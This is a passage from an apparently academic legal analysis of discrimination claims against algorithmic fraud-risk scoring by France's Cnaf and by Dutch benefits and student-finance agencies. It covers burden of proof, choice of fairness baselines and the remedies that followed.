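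Cnaf argued that the burden of proof can shift only if there is an identified victim. This is hard to reconcile with *Feryn*, *Accept* and *NH*, in which an organisation or equality body could rely on the presumption without an identified victim. A better objection is that Directive 79/7 contains no rule on the burden of proof. The claimants reply that the Court of Justice shifted the burden in equal pay cases before any legislation required it, and they have asked the Conseil d'État to refer the question to that court if it has doubts. The French act of 2008 has its own rule on the burden of proof, which may make the reference unnecessary. The working group also recorded in its minutes that Cnaf has to show that its models do not discriminate.

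The claimants never saw the 2018 model they were challenging and could analyse only the 2010 and 2014 versions. Cnaf refused to release the 2018 model, and the French commission on access to documents accepted the refusal because disclosure could help fraudsters. The Défenseur des droits thought that the claimants could not be required to provide more evidence and that what they had raised a presumption of indirect discrimination. French administrative courts can also order an authority to produce a document and, if it does not, treat the claimant's allegations as established. On 15 January 2026 Cnaf published the code of its new model, which weakens its case for keeping the 2018 model secret.

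The claim of direct discrimination is weaker. In the 2014 model, a recent separation, divorce or bereavement multiplied the odds by 1.85, and women head about 95% of the single-parent families that the fund supports. The claimants conclude that the criterion is inseparable from sex, as pregnancy is. But unlike pregnancy, single parenthood also affects men, and they seem to fare no better. Lone fathers were about 1% of households and 5% of those checked, compared with 14% and 45% for lone mothers. These rounded figures suggest that the model penalises single parents of either sex. That fits indirect sex discrimination, or direct discrimination because of family situation. French law forbids discrimination on that second ground, but the directives do not.

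Cnaf answers the direct discrimination claim by arguing that it needs household data to calculate benefits. The claimants rightly distinguish this use from risk scoring. Cnaf may need to know that a couple has separated to pay the correct amount, but that doesn't make the separation a reason for suspicion. Cnaf can add that the 2026 model has no variable for single parents. Almost all single parents fall into a category called "other situations", which contains 68% of households and leaves the score unchanged. The working group found the category confusing and recommended that Cnaf explain or redraw it.

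Cnaf defends the indirect effect by arguing that payments that depend on income and family circumstances produce more errors, and that people on low incomes receive more of these payments. It also told the ethics committee that without a model, inspectors might choose files by their own, possibly biased, criteria (*Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données*, 2025). The claimants reply that the state made the rules complicated and cannot use the resulting mistakes as a justification. They suggest random checks, or targeting known patterns of serious fraud.

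The Défenseur des droits accepted that protecting public money and fighting fraud are legitimate aims, but found that Cnaf had not shown that checking some groups so much more was necessary and appropriate. In an April 2026 report on benefit-fraud checks, it again criticised the justification as approximate (Défenseur des droits, 2026).

La Quadrature du Net expected a public hearing in spring 2026, but no judgment appears to have followed by early December. If the court annuls Cnaf's refusal to abandon the scoring, its reasoning about the 2018 model will matter for the new one, because the two produce similar results. Under the old model, single-parent families made up 43% of the files in the top 5% of scores. The new model has one part for the period before France began to pre-fill income declarations, where their share is still 43%, and another for the period since, where it is 40%.

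### Claimants, overpayments or fraud as the baseline

The apparent disparity for single-parent families depends on what a court compares their scores with. These families made up 49% of the top 1% of scores under the 2018 model, which is about three times their 16% share of households but less than twice their 27% share of long and large overpayments.

If single-parent families made up 16% of households and received 49% of the checks, they were about five times as likely to be checked as other households. According to the working group's minutes, 31% of single-parent families had a long overpayment, compared with 18% of all households, which implies about 15.5% of other households. Single-parent families were therefore about twice as likely to have a long overpayment, but about five times as likely to be checked.

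This does not prove that the model overestimates their risk, because checking only the highest scores can exaggerate a difference between groups even if every score is accurate. Suppose a fund has 200 single-parent households and 800 others, and checks only the 100 households it scores at 70% risk.

| | Single-parent households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| All households | 200 | 800 |
| Checked, with a 70% risk | 50 | 50 |
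| Overpayments among those checked | 35 | 35 |
| Overpayments among those not checked | 27 of 150 | 90 of 750 |
| All overpayments | 62 (31%) | 125 (16%) |

Single parents are 20% of these households but account for 33% of the overpayments and 50% of the checks. Inspectors find an overpayment in 70% of the checks on either group, so the fund can say that it suspects nobody without reason. But among households with no overpayment, it checks 15 of 138 single-parent families (11%) and 15 of 675 others (2%). It also misses most of the overpayments to other households. The fund and the claimants therefore rely on different measures of fairness, and the ethics committee noted that no algorithm can satisfy all such measures.

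Under the method of *Seymour-Smith*, the first comparison should use all claimants, because the system scores all of them. The share of overpayments should be considered at the justification stage, where the fund has to prove it. Otherwise an authority could hide a disadvantage by choosing what to look for. For example, a target of €1,000 instead of €600 might flag a different group of claimants. When the working group asked about this, Cnaf replied that testing the effect would require building a new model.

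For a claim of sex discrimination, the court also needs to know what share of all women and what share of all men the checks affect, including those in couples. Figures that cover only single parents are not enough to calculate these shares, although they strongly suggest that women are worse off.

Fraud is the least suitable baseline for this system. Cnaf classed only 7% of the checks as fraud, since most errors are unintentional and the model does not look for intent. Fraud figures also depend on whom officials check. If they check one group five times as often as another and both cheat at the same rate, they will record five times as much fraud in the first group. An authority using fraud as its baseline therefore needs a random sample, but fraud may be too rare in a sample of 12,000 files for reliable comparisons between small groups.

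The working group expected single-parent families to receive about half of the checks if Cnaf examined 1% of households, but 40% to 43% if it examined 5%. Checking more households would narrow the relative gap but subject more single parents to checks, so a smaller gap would not necessarily be better for them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax authority's benefits office used a model that scored applications for childcare benefit and passed those with high scores to officials. Parents whom the office accused of errors or fraud often had to repay the entire benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee called their treatment an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

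In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority reported that the model had treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The office had also kept data on the second nationality of Dutch citizens, which it did not need, and in May 2018 it still held such data on 1.4 million people. Directive 2000/43 does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality, so a claimant relying on it would have had to show discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin. The data protection authority did not have to show this. It treated the use of nationality as discriminatory and therefore as improper processing of personal data, and in 2021 it imposed a fine of €2.75 million.

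A fine does not prove that a particular parent suffered discrimination. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights addressed this problem in a preliminary investigation published in 2022. The Institute can examine state decisions about social protection only where they concern race, which in Dutch law includes ethnic origin. It found that the office had selected people of foreign origin for checks more often than others, and considered this enough for a presumption of discrimination. In individual complaints, the office would therefore have to prove that it had not discriminated.

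Each parent therefore does not have to reconstruct how the model scored her, much as the judges in *D.H.* declined to examine the eighteen school placements separately. The office can still try to rebut the presumption with the parent's own file, as the Amsterdam university did with its log data, but poor records weaken its rebuttal.

### Student-finance checks in the Netherlands

DUO, the Dutch agency for student finance, pays higher grants to students who live away from their parents. To find students who claimed the higher grant while living at home, it used a simple profile instead of a trained model. Students scored higher if they were in vocational education, were young or had an address close to their parents' home. None of these variables refers to ethnic origin. In 2023 journalists reported that nearly all the accused students whom lawyers had represented came from migrant families.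 These students were not a representative sample, but the figures prompted an official inquiry.

The consultancy PwC, which carried out the inquiry for the ministry, concluded in March 2024 that the checks had indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background, and the education minister apologised. The data protection authority reached a similar conclusion that November, finding that between 2013 and 2022 DUO had selected 21,500 students for checks partly using the profile, without an adequate justification for the criteria.

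Living near one's parents may well be more common among students who falsely claim to have left home, but many students with a migration background have an honest reason to live nearby, such as a vocational college in the same town. A higher rate of detected fraud could not justify the profile unless DUO compared it with the rate in random checks.

In November 2024 the government set aside €61 million to repay fines and reclaimed grants to more than 10,000 students, because DUO had selected them unlawfully. Repayment did not depend on a student's origin, so no student had to prove that the profile had picked them because of it.
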